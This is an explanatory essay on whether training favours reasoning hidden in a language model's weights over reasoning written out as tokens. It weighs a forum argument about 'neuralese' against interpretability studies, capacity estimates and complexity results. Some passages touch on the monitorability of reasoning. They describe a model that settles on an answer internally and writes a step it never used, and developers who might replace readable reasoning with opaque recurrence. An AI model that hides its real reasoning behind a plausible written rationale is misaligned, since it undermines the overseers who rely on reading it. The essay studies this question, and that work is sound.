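# Does gradient descent favour reasoning inside a model's weights over reasoning written out as tokens?

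## Two places where a language model can reason

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions by running such a network repeatedly, adding a small piece of text each time. The network can reason in two places. It can write out intermediate steps and read them back before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought, or written reasoning. It can also carry out the steps internally, in the numbers it computes while producing a single piece of text, which is called latent reasoning. The difference matters to people who want to supervise AI systems, because hardly anyone can interpret those numbers, while written steps are readable by anyone.

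According to one argument, gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, should favour latent reasoning because a network's weights offer more room than text for combining many steps. The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" can illustrate most of the terms needed to assess this argument. The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

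### Inside a forward pass

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the network runs once on the input tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of typically several thousand numbers) at each token position. A stack of layers updates this vector, called the hidden state, step by step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the process. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The layers in between add whatever they compute, and at the top the vector is multiplied by a fixed matrix to give a score for each token in the vocabulary.

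A layer processes each position separately except during attention, an operation that brings information to a position from the hidden states at earlier positions. When a model processes the question mark at the end of the Tesla question, attention makes the earlier words "element" and "Tesla" available there.

After the last layer, the sampling step converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by probability. The program appends that token to the text and starts the next forward pass. The final vector holds thousands of numbers, but only the identity of the chosen token returns to the first layer. Earlier hidden states stay available through attention, but a layer can read only what lower layers have produced, so information moves forward along the text and up through the layers, never down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah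 (2026) conclude in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only way for a transformer to carry a result from later layers back to earlier ones.

A transformer can do a lot of parallel work in one pass, but its number of layers caps the length of any serial chain, in which each step needs the result of the one before it. Finding the ages at which ten inventors died is parallel, because the ten lookups can run side by side. Finding Tesla's age at death and then the element with that atomic number is serial, because the model can't look up the element until it has the first answer, 86. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the longest chain a model can run without passing through readable text. Writing a token resets the count of serial steps, since the next pass begins at the bottom layer with the result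 already in the input.

The operations in each layer depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while it answers. Gradient descent sets the weights by measuring the error in the model's output, computing which small change to each weight would reduce that error, making those changes, and repeating. In pretraining, the model receives real text, mostly written by people, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It predicts each token from the real tokens before it, not from its own earlier predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, a grader scores the outcome, for example by checking the final answer, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that pretraining pushes written steps to look like human writing, whereas reinforcement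 learning on hard problems separately pushes them to be useful.

### The Tesla question, aloud and in silence

A model that is allowed to write before it answers might produce "Tesla died at 86. Element 86 is radon." By the time it samples "86", the network has made one hop, which is a single lookup or inference in a chain. Later forward passes receive 86 as input at the bottom layer, so only the hop from 86 to radon remains. Each hop can use the full stack of layers.

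Now suppose the instructions demand the answer at once, so that the first token out has to be the beginning of "radon". Both hops must fit into the computation behind that one token. Somewhere in the lower or middle layers, the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the age at which Tesla died" has to come to encode 86. Attention can then bring that information to the final position, where higher layers look up the element. The number 86 is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that links the two hops, and in the silent case it never appears as text. In the notation of Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the hops are two functions:

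r₁(Tesla) = 86, r₂(86) = radon, so r₂(r₁(Tesla)) = radon.

Tesla is the head entity and radon the answer entity.

Something close to this layered sequence occurs in practice. The Anthropic team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and inspected its hidden states with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how strongly a hidden state pushes the model towards producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the output. In the lens's ranking of words, 21 reached the top first, 42 some layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the output.

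### Three computations that end in radon

A person who sees only the word "radon" cannot tell how the model arrived at it. The model may have recalled that Tesla died at 86 and then that radon is element 86. It may have stored a direct link between Tesla and radon from a trivia page in its training text. Or it may have guessed, since ages at death cluster in the seventies and eighties, and a model with no information about Tesla could beat chance by naming a heavy element. The memorised link and the guess are both shortcuts that give the right answer without carrying out the intermediate steps.

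Yang and colleagues built a test set around this problem. They take the combined questions for which a model gets both single facts right on their own (Tesla's age at death, the name of element 86) and measure latent composability, the share of those questions it also answers correctly without writing the bridge. To exclude memorised links, they dropped every question whose head and answer entities appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. These corpora stand in for the models' real training data, which developers rarely publish, though a check against Google Search on some of the questions gave similar results. They also removed questions a model could guess from a name alone, such as which country the University of Washington is in.

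To exclude guesses, Yang and colleagues used a check from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). They removed the specific information from each question and asked the model again. If it still answered "radon" when the question mentioned only "the age at which the person died", its correct answer to the original was not evidence of reasoning, and they dropped the question. The check is conservative, since a model might have reasoned its way to an answer that it would also have guessed. They also discarded responses that listed several candidates or included the bridge in the output ("86, radon").

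Measured composability was about three times as high on a comparison set that had nearly the same mix of questions but lacked these precautions. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, an older and widely used collection, the head and answer entities appear together in at least one document in a single public corpus, so high scores on such questions are weak evidence of reasoning.

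Applied to Tesla, the tests come apart like this:

| Observation | Reasoning through 86 | Memorised link | Guess from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and radon never share a training document | still radon | fails | still radon |
| "Tesla" becomes "the person" | radon drops away | radon drops away | still radon |
| "Tesla" becomes "Edison", who died at 84 | polonium | fails, unless a second link exists | still radon |
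| The hidden state changes from 86 to 79 | gold | still radon | still radon |

The last row requires access to the inside of the model, and it gives the most direct evidence. Finding the bridge entity in the hidden states is weaker evidence. An early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), used 45,595 pairs of prompts to estimate how often a model internally recalls a bridge entity that the prompt only describes. But a model might recall the entity without using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the research paper, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

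Editing the hidden state shows whether the model uses the bridge to reach its answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Anthropic researchers found "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the "spider" component of the hidden state with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new bridge in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by about 17% of the network's depth. This makes another explanation the researchers considered look unlikely, namely that the "spider" component already contained some information about "8" and the swap changed the answer directly.

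For a bridge like 86, a failed swap would be weaker evidence than a failed swap of "spider". In a related experiment, the same Anthropic team swapped concepts across many different questions, and the swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small integers by some other internal route, or the lens may fit them badly, and the researchers leave both explanations open.

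A written step may also play no part in producing the answer. When Anthropic introduced its work on tracing computations inside Claude, it asked whether a written explanation shows the steps the model took or a plausible argument for an answer it had already reached. A model could settle on "radon" internally and write "Tesla died at 86" without using that step. The corresponding test is to change the written 86 to 79 and let the model continue. If it still concludes "radon", it was not using the written number to compute the answer.

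### Which route training reaches

If the training data contained the Tesla question with radon as the correct answer, written reasoning, latent reasoning and a memorised link would all produce that answer. Which of them the trained model ends up with would depend on inductive bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. They include the architecture, the training algorithm and the network's initial weights.

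Every learner needs such a bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives an example with rules that assign a yes or a no to each of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs. A training set that fixes the output for half of the combinations leaves 2⁶⁴ rules, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit it perfectly. A learner that picks one of these rules at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations. Real networks often do much better, so they do not pick at random.

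One way to measure the bias is by how much data a solution needs. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when it began with specially prepared weights, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000. For questions like the Tesla one, the equivalent would be to compare how many training examples a model needs before it can answer silently with how many it needs before it can answer by writing out its reasoning.

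The order in which solutions appear during training is another sign. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers learn simple functions first. Yang and colleagues looked for a similar order in OLMo 7B, a model whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They found 13 questions that the model learned to answer by combining facts, and for 12 of them it learned the individual facts first. The sample is tiny, drawn from 110 questions where the model knew both facts, but for these questions the researchers could verify that the head entity and the answer never appeared together in the training text.

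The amount of data can also change which solution wins. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where the total cost of a solution is

cost of describing the rule + cost of describing the data, given the rule.

With little data, a crude shortcut gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. A more complex rule replaces it only once that rule shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length needed to state it. On this account, a model should memorise a handful of links when there are few questions like the Tesla one, and learn a general two-hop procedure when there are very many, because the list of links grows with the number of questions while the procedure stays the same length.

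Researchers can also train many copies of a network that differ only in their random starting point and count how often each solution appears. A single run is poor evidence of a tendency. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that near the point where a capability emerges, random variation splits models into clusters that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms. Repeating a large training run hundreds of times costs too much, so these counts come from small models. Sampling random weights without training them may be a less expensive substitute. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes earlier work which argued, on preliminary evidence, that the chance of training reaching a solution is proportional to how often random weights produce it.

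Results from small networks with random starting weights may not carry over to a large pretrained one. When Bencomo and colleagues optimised the starting weights of 430 models for particular kinds of task, large differences between architectures shrank or disappeared. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from pretrained weights, which probably account for much of the bias at that stage.

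Suppose a model could solve a problem by either route, because it has enough layers for every hop and is allowed to write. The question about gradient descent is which route the model comes to use when it is trained on next tokens or on rewards for correct answers. A proof that some setting of the weights answers the Tesla question silently does little to answer this, because training may never find that setting. A problem with more hops than the layers can hold doesn't test inductive bias, because writing is the only route available. A model that answers "radon" because it saw the two names side by side in training has used neither route.

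## The argument that weights offer more room than tokens

The argument comes from *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post by the research group Aether. Neuralese is an informal name for reasoning that a model carries forward as vectors instead of words. The post lists six reasons to expect AI companies to move to it and seven to expect them not to. The fifth reason in favour is about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment to the weights from a small batch of examples. The author writes that, intuitively, SGD should favour learning good step-by-step algorithms directly in the weights over learning to output tokens that serve as the steps. Weight space has "much more room" than token space for finding the best way to combine many complex steps, as long as a single forward pass can represent them all.

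The original makes this case in two sentences, which run several claims together. Pulled apart, it needs four premises:

- ROOM: weights and hidden states can encode far more ways of combining reasoning steps than sequences of tokens can.
- FIT: the steps that a problem needs fit into one forward pass.
- REACH: gradient descent can find weights that carry out those steps there.
- PREFERENCE: when the silent route and the written route both fit the training data, training takes the silent one.

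This division is a reconstruction. The post states ROOM and PREFERENCE explicitly and includes FIT as a proviso. REACH came up only in the comments, where a reader asked how the argument differed from the familiar complaint that text is a narrow channel. The author answered that the complaint is mainly about waste, while this argument is about ease of learning. The author's claim was that optimising weights to implement a good algorithm should be easier than optimising them to write tokens that eventually form one, "conditional on there being efficient optimization methods for both". In the same reply, the author called the argument the most handwavy in the post, wondered whether it should have been left out, and admitted having no strong evidence either way.

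FIT is easier to accept for the neuralese models discussed in the post than for ordinary transformers. The post sets its threshold for neuralese at 10,000 heavy operations, such as matrix multiplications, performed in sequence without passing through readable text. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 94 layers, performs about 470 in a forward pass. A recurrent model, which feeds its hidden states back into its own lower layers, could reach 10,000 by repeating this loop, while an ordinary transformer is limited by its fixed number of layers.

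### The bits in a token and in a hidden state

The usual case for ROOM is a piece of arithmetic. Picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits of information, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

On these figures, one hidden state holds as many bits as 3,946 tokens. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of AI development, also uses 16.6 bits per token and puts the potential gain from passing vectors at more than a thousandfold. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a smaller hidden state of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of roughly 2,700.

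When a model writes its reasoning out as tokens, it mostly loses information about the alternatives. Before it writes a word, its hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or doubt about which is right. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, explains that decoding this state into one token discards everything except the chosen word. If a model is undecided between 84 and 86 for Tesla's age at death and writes "86", the text doesn't show that 84 was also a candidate. Coconut, a method the same paper examines, skips the decoding and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning can outperform written reasoning on tasks that reward backtracking or exploring several branches at once.

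Many reasoning steps need far less than this width, though. Tesla's age is one of about 120 possibilities, which takes fewer than 7 bits. A complete chess position, with 13 possible contents for each of 64 squares, takes at most 237 bits, or 15 tokens if the model could use its vocabulary as efficiently as possible. The gap of nearly 4,000 to one matters when a step has to pass on many weighted alternatives, but hardly matters when it passes on a name or a number.

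### Why raw bits overstate the room

The figure of 65,536 treats every pattern of bits in the hidden state as a separate message. Most patterns aren't. Flipping the last binary digit of one number out of 4,096 barely changes what the next layer computes, so the next layer can't read anything from it. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, allow for this by counting only the reliable bits in each number, which they write as B_eff. Their upper limits on what a chain of reasoning can pass along are

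written: N × log₂|V|

latent: T × g × d × B_eff

where N is the number of tokens, |V| the size of the vocabulary, T the number of reasoning steps, g the number of vectors per step and d the number of entries in each vector. Everything now depends on how far B_eff falls below 16.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much text one vector can hold. The researchers froze a language model, placed a vector in front of a text, and used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, reproduced 1,568 tokens of book text from a single vector with 99% accuracy. A vector of that size has enough raw bits to encode about 3,860 tokens from the model's vocabulary.

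The token count overstates how much text the vector stores, because a language model can guess many words of a book without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured information gain, which is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text when the model has the vector. The gain averaged about 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and 4,541 for strings of random words. These values are close even though the texts are very different, which suggests that the limit comes from the vector and the model reading it rather than from the text. The vector has 4,096 entries, so 4,866 bits is about 1.2 reliable bits per entry, or 7% of the raw figure.

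The raw bit count also overstates how much information a token carries. The same 4,866 bits spread over 1,568 tokens is about 3 bits per token, far below the ceiling of 17, because most prose is predictable from the text before it. After both figures are reduced, much of the hidden state's advantage remains.

The lead looks weaker once the model has to use what the vector stores. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the 99% accuracy depended on teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, average accuracy fell to about 40%, because an error in the first word or two disrupted everything after it. They fixed this problem by adding one target token at a time until the vector could hold no more, which produced vectors from which the model reproduced 1,438 tokens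 on average without a mistake.

Tarasov and colleagues then tested crammed vectors on ordinary tasks. On multiple-choice benchmarks, a model did consistently worse with such a vector in front of the text, even though it could still read the original text. When the model had to write out its answers, it lost almost all of its ability, and blocking the vector's influence in the early layers restored it. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting a text and does not represent the content in a form the model can use flexibly. They also cut models down to their first few layers and found that capacity rose with the number of layers they kept, so part of a vector's apparent capacity comes from the network that unpacks it.

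These vectors also differ from anything a model produces while reasoning. Kuratov and colleagues ran a separate optimisation for every text, whereas a silent reasoner must produce a useful hidden state in one pass. They note that when a trained network compresses the text, exact reconstruction is usually limited to about ten tokens per vector. Lossy methods reach several hundred, with a substantial drop in quality. Ten to one is still an advantage, though far smaller than 4,000 to one, and a reasoner can often do without the exact wording. Neither cramming experiment measures how much of a hidden state the next reasoning step can use, which is what ROOM depends on.

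### Written chains can grow

A written chain can grow until it has more possible values than a hidden state, whose size is fixed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ⁿ different sequences of n tokens. A hidden state of 65,536 bits has about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible values, and a chain of 3,946 tokens is long enough to exceed that number.

A model also keeps its hidden states when it writes, and later positions can still read them through attention. The limit of 16.6 bits applies only to the route from late layers back to early ones, which a silent model lacks. Writing therefore adds a narrow channel without removing any of the wide ones. A model that can write can also answer at once, so it can do anything that a single silent pass can do. This reverses ROOM for an ordinary transformer, because the written route has at least as much room as the silent one.

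One reply is that longer written reasoning costs more money, because every token takes a forward pass. Zhu and colleagues point out that natural language can force a model into redundant computation. For the same number of passes, a chain of vectors could carry more information than a chain of words. Another reply is that hidden reasoning could get longer too. The sixth argument in the Aether post is that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, because a recurrent model could do everything that a transformer does with written reasoning and also run long hidden chains wherever those are more efficient. That may well be right, but it applies to recurrent models, and as far as the *AI 2027* team knew in April 2025, no leading company had built such recurrence into its frontier models.

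### One copy of the machinery or several

Suppose that a model stores its table of the elements in layers 10 to 15 and recalls ages at death in layers 15 to 20. If it writes the age "86" as a token, the number re-enters at the first layer and can be looked up in the table. If it reasons silently, 86 appears at layer 20, above the table, so the model needs a second copy of the table in later layers. A silent chain of five hops may need five sets of machinery in successive layers, whereas written steps can reuse the same weights. The duplicates take up weights that could have stored something else, so the model has less room for silent reasoning than its size suggests. On the compression account that Kasetty and colleagues defend, the duplicates also make the silent rule longer to describe, which counts against it when training data is limited.

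Looped models avoid the duplication. Zhu and colleagues trace a line of designs, beginning with the Universal Transformer, that run a hidden state through the same layers again and again, in some cases with a mechanism that decides when to stop. In their notation, leaving out the details of what each function takes in, the routes differ by one operation:

written: next token = Decode(Transform(current state))

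latent: next state = Transform(current state)

A looped model can reuse its weights, much as a model does when it writes out a chain of thought, while keeping the full width of the hidden state. This answers the objection, but again with an architecture other than the ordinary transformer.

### A large space and where training lands

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights whether the model reasons silently or writes out its steps, because the weights also produce the written steps. The weights can encode a procedure that finishes the task in one pass, or one that does a single step and writes down the result. We don't know how many settings of the weights encode each kind of procedure, and we can't infer this from the number of bits in a hidden state. A space with more ways to combine steps also has more wrong ways to combine them. If training reaches solutions about as often as random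 weights produce them, as some work on random networks suggests, then what matters is how common the correct silent solutions are, not how many exotic ones exist.

Chen and colleagues describe a case where a model had room to reason internally but training failed to make use of it. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a series of latent steps before its answer and trained it on school maths problems with only the final answer as a target. It did no better than a version with no intermediate steps, while the same network learned well from written steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports a similar result for multi-digit multiplication, where ordinary fine-tuning settles in a poor local optimum even though a solution that works without written steps exists.

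A defender can answer that latent steps at least allow exact credit. In the discussion under *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, a commenter proposes letting a model take many latent steps before a known good answer, then running backpropagation, the calculation that traces an error back to each weight, through the entire chain. Sampling a token interrupts that calculation. This advantage is real in principle and is probably the best support for PREFERENCE. But Chen and colleagues tried a similar recipe, and it failed. Their test of a single small model on school maths can't show that the recipe would fail at scale, but whoever relies on REACH still has to show that it works.

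### Whether the narrow channel is a handicap

The reader who questioned the argument in the Aether comments also suggested that losing information might help. Rigid logical operations are hard to represent in continuous vectors, and having to pass through tokens could push a model towards clean, separate steps. The post also mentions that discrete units may be more reliable and easier to correct. A vector that stands for 86 can drift with each operation until it stands for something between 86 and 87, whereas the token "86" is the same each time the model reads it. The post also raises the idea that early layers can specialise in processing fresh input if they don't have to deal with everything accumulated at the top of the previous pass.

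The post counters this with a point from Eric Drexler, who has written on how neural networks might represent meaning. He suggests it would be strange if the best internal language for a machine that can handle rich vectors consisted of symbols for speech sounds. This is a stronger reason to doubt that English is optimal than to doubt that some discrete code is useful, and the post's author accepted the reader's point as reasonable.

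### The case for weak forward passes and helpful written steps

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, has argued the opposite in a series of forum comments. He was responding to an estimate of around 15% for the chance that AI becomes able to automate research and development while its forward passes are still too weak for non-trivial planning. He thought the chance was much higher.

Part of Cirstea's case is about the cost of training. *AI 2027* illustrates the problem with the sentence "This is an example". An ordinary transformer can learn to predict every word of it at once, because the correct earlier words are known in advance. A model that passes a vector from each position to the bottom layer of the next must compute the positions one by one, which leaves expensive hardware idle. This gives developers a reason to keep architectures parallel, and Cirstea cites complexity results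 that limit how much serial work a parallel architecture can do in one pass. He adds that writing out steps raises this limit, and that more steps raise it further. In principle, he notes, even a linear next-token predictor could compute anything computable if its training text contained sufficiently fine-grained steps. Developers can therefore get serial depth from written steps and keep the forward pass shallow.

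The other part is about learning. Cirstea points to theoretical results in which written steps make a task easier to learn as well as possible to express. This bears on REACH and PREFERENCE more than on ROOM, because training could still find the route with less room first. An experiment on shortest-path problems fits his view. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers did substantially better when they learned to produce intermediate steps between the problem and the solution. Training on inefficient traces could also work better than training on optimal ones, even when the researchers padded the optimal traces with redundant steps to match their length. This is evidence against the idea that economy of expression decides what a network learns. The result shows that good written steps help a learner, but the task is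 artificial and the researchers supplied the traces, so it doesn't show that a learner would come up with such steps itself.

The first counter-argument in the Aether post is that natural language may be a strong local optimum, a solution that small changes to the weights only make worse. Language models can learn from the enormous number of reasoning traces people have already written, such as those in textbooks and forum answers, but no comparable library of vectors exists from which a recurrent model could learn efficient latent steps. A model also has to produce essays, emails and code in the end, so one that thought in very different concepts would have the extra work of translating them.

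How long the argument about computing efficiency holds depends on how developers divide computation between pretraining and later stages. Recurrence is a much bigger drawback in pretraining, where all the words are known beforehand, than in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its tokens one at a time anyway. According to the Aether post, companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on later stages, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. The *AI 2027* team expected this shift, together with better techniques, to make neuralese much more attractive by April 2027. Cirstea's point about learning doesn't depend on that ratio. However, he allows that developers might use written steps for a phase of training, then distil them into the model or replace them with less transparent recurrence. The model would then no longer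 reason in text, even though it had learned to reason that way.

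## How many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass

Whether all the steps of a problem fit into one forward pass, the premise called FIT, often depends more on the kind of chain the steps form than on its length. A model can compute some long chains in a few layers, while others seem to need more layers with every added step. Counting layers and steps is therefore not enough to check FIT.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

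Suppose a light switch starts off, and each person on a list either flips it or leaves it alone. Its final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so the flips can be counted in parallel rather than followed one person at a time. If each person instead rearranges five cups in a row, the order of the moves matters, and counting them is no longer enough. Nobody knows how to find the final arrangement in a number of parallel rounds that stays fixed as the list grows.

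Complexity theorists describe this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the longest path through the circuit must stay the same length. The circuits can include threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. The switch problem is in TC⁰, but the cup problem is outside it unless TC⁰ equals the class NC¹, which most experts doubt.

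Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass of a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰. Their main assumption is that every number inside the network has on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. For a million tokens that is around 20 bits, enough to point to any position in the text but far too few to pack the whole text into one vector. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is a stricter limit once texts are long enough. The result follows from the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

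If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, then one pass of a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar generates the sentence. These limits apply once inputs are large enough and mainly concern exact solutions, so a transformer might still solve every instance that people give it in practice.

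On the cup problem, though, the limit appears at modest sizes. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version with 60 permitted rearrangements and lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each move solved every length, while models that had to answer at once did well only on short lists. The latter tracked the cups correctly up to a point in the list that depended on their number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* also proves that the limit applies however a model was trained, and that replacing the written steps with filler tokens doesn't remove it.

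If a problem is outside TC⁰, this means only that no constant-depth circuit gets every instance right, and one might still get nearly all of them right. The cup problem is an extreme case, because even the best constant-depth circuit does no better than guessing on long lists, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

### What written steps add

In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing t tokens before it answers. Their main result places CoT(t), the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens, between two standard classes:

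TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t + log n) contains those it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. The left-hand side comes from a construction in which the transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine.

The gain depends on how the number of reasoning tokens, t, grows with the length of the input, n. If t grows only like log n, the gain is slight at best, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few tokens would help solve. With about n tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, including one that solves the cup problem. With about n², it can check whether a path leads from one node of a directed network to another. With polynomially many, it can solve exactly the problems in P, although running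 a large model that many times is rarely practical.

These positive results assume an idealised transformer in which each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and normalisation can act on a chosen part of the hidden state. The upper limits hold with or without these assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues for models with finite precision. Writing out steps lets such a model solve serial problems with a constant number of layers, when it would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to the problem's length.

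### Eight hops in four layers

A transformer can still do better than one hop per layer. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which every hop combines a fact stored in the weights with a fact given in the prompt. In one example, the model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and must work out what day John plays. To answer, it has to supply from its weights the fact that a quarterback plays football.

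In the formal version there are N items, and each hop sends every item to another one. For eight hops starting from item x, the answer is

(σ₈ ∘ π₈ ∘ … ∘ σ₂ ∘ π₂ ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x)

where each π is a table stored in the weights, each σ is a table in the prompt, and the functions apply from right to left. The obvious method follows x through the hops one at a time. The construction by Wang and colleagues works on all the hops at once, and for every item that could enter them. The first layer computes where each hop sends each item. Every later layer joins two chains of equal length, which doubles the distance covered:

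| Layer | Hops covered by the chain that starts at hop 1 | Chain it has just joined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1–2 | hop 2 |
| 3 | 1–4 | hops 3–4 |
| 4 | 1–8 | hops 5–8 |

Attention joins short chains of hops into longer ones. After layer 3, the position for item x at hop 1 holds the result of four hops, say item 7. In layer 4, it attends to the position for item 7 at hop 5, which already holds the result of four more hops from item 7, and copies it. Eight hops therefore take log₂(8) + 1 = 4 layers, and 1,024 hops take only 11.

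The prompt needs a token for every item at every hop, and in the basic construction the hidden state must be kN(3 + log₂ k) entries wide for k hops over N items. With ten items and eight hops, that is 80 tokens and 480 entries. With ten items and 1,024 hops, it is 10,240 tokens and 133,120 entries, although a variant needs fewer when the hops share stored tables. Most of the computation is for starting points other than the one in the question.

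The same requirement makes doubling a poor fit for questions like the Tesla one. To combine "the age at which a person died" with "the element with that atomic number" before knowing the person, a model would have to work out the answer for every person the question might be about. That is manageable for ten items but not for all the people in an encyclopedia. For chains of facts about the world, a model probably has to find each bridge entity before it can look up the next one.

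### When a position cannot read ahead

Doubling faces another obstacle in the models behind chatbots. These are decoder-only transformers, where each position can read earlier positions but not later ones. If a prompt lists the hops in order, doubling requires the position for hop 1 to read from hop 5, which comes later in the text. Wang and colleagues use a transformer where positions can also read later ones.

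Listing the hops in reverse would solve that problem, but it doesn't always help. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, devised a task in which the prompt already gives the last function first. Each function f also needs an extra input w, and all of the extra inputs come at the end of the prompt:

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

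The positions that hold the functions can't attend to the extra inputs, so they can't compose the functions in advance without preparing for every possible value of those inputs. The inputs are available at the end positions, but by then the model has to apply the functions more or less one at a time.

For this task, the size of an L-layer decoder has to grow polynomially with the length of the prompt, but a decoder with one more layer can be far smaller. An encoder, whose positions can read in both directions, needs only on the order of log L layers. A single-layer decoder is enough if it can write L intermediate steps. Unlike the limits based on TC⁰, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

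It says little about models of practical size, however. The proof applies when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per entry and n the length of the prompt. A layer with 32 heads of 128 entries at 16 bits gives 65,536 on the left. Even for a one-layer model, the exponent on the right is only 1/16, so the prompt would need more than 10⁷⁷ tokens before the theorem ruled anything out. For deeper models the required length is larger still. Chen, Peng and Wu show that a decoder can't always use the doubling trick, but not that today's models are too shallow for any particular chain of hops.

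### Chains that may resist compression

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* is about problems where even doubling the number of layers wouldn't help. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only like a power of log n, where n is the input length, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition the cup problem is parallel, because a circuit can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A transformer with a fixed number of layers still fails once the list of moves is long enough, but a few more layers let it handle much longer lists.

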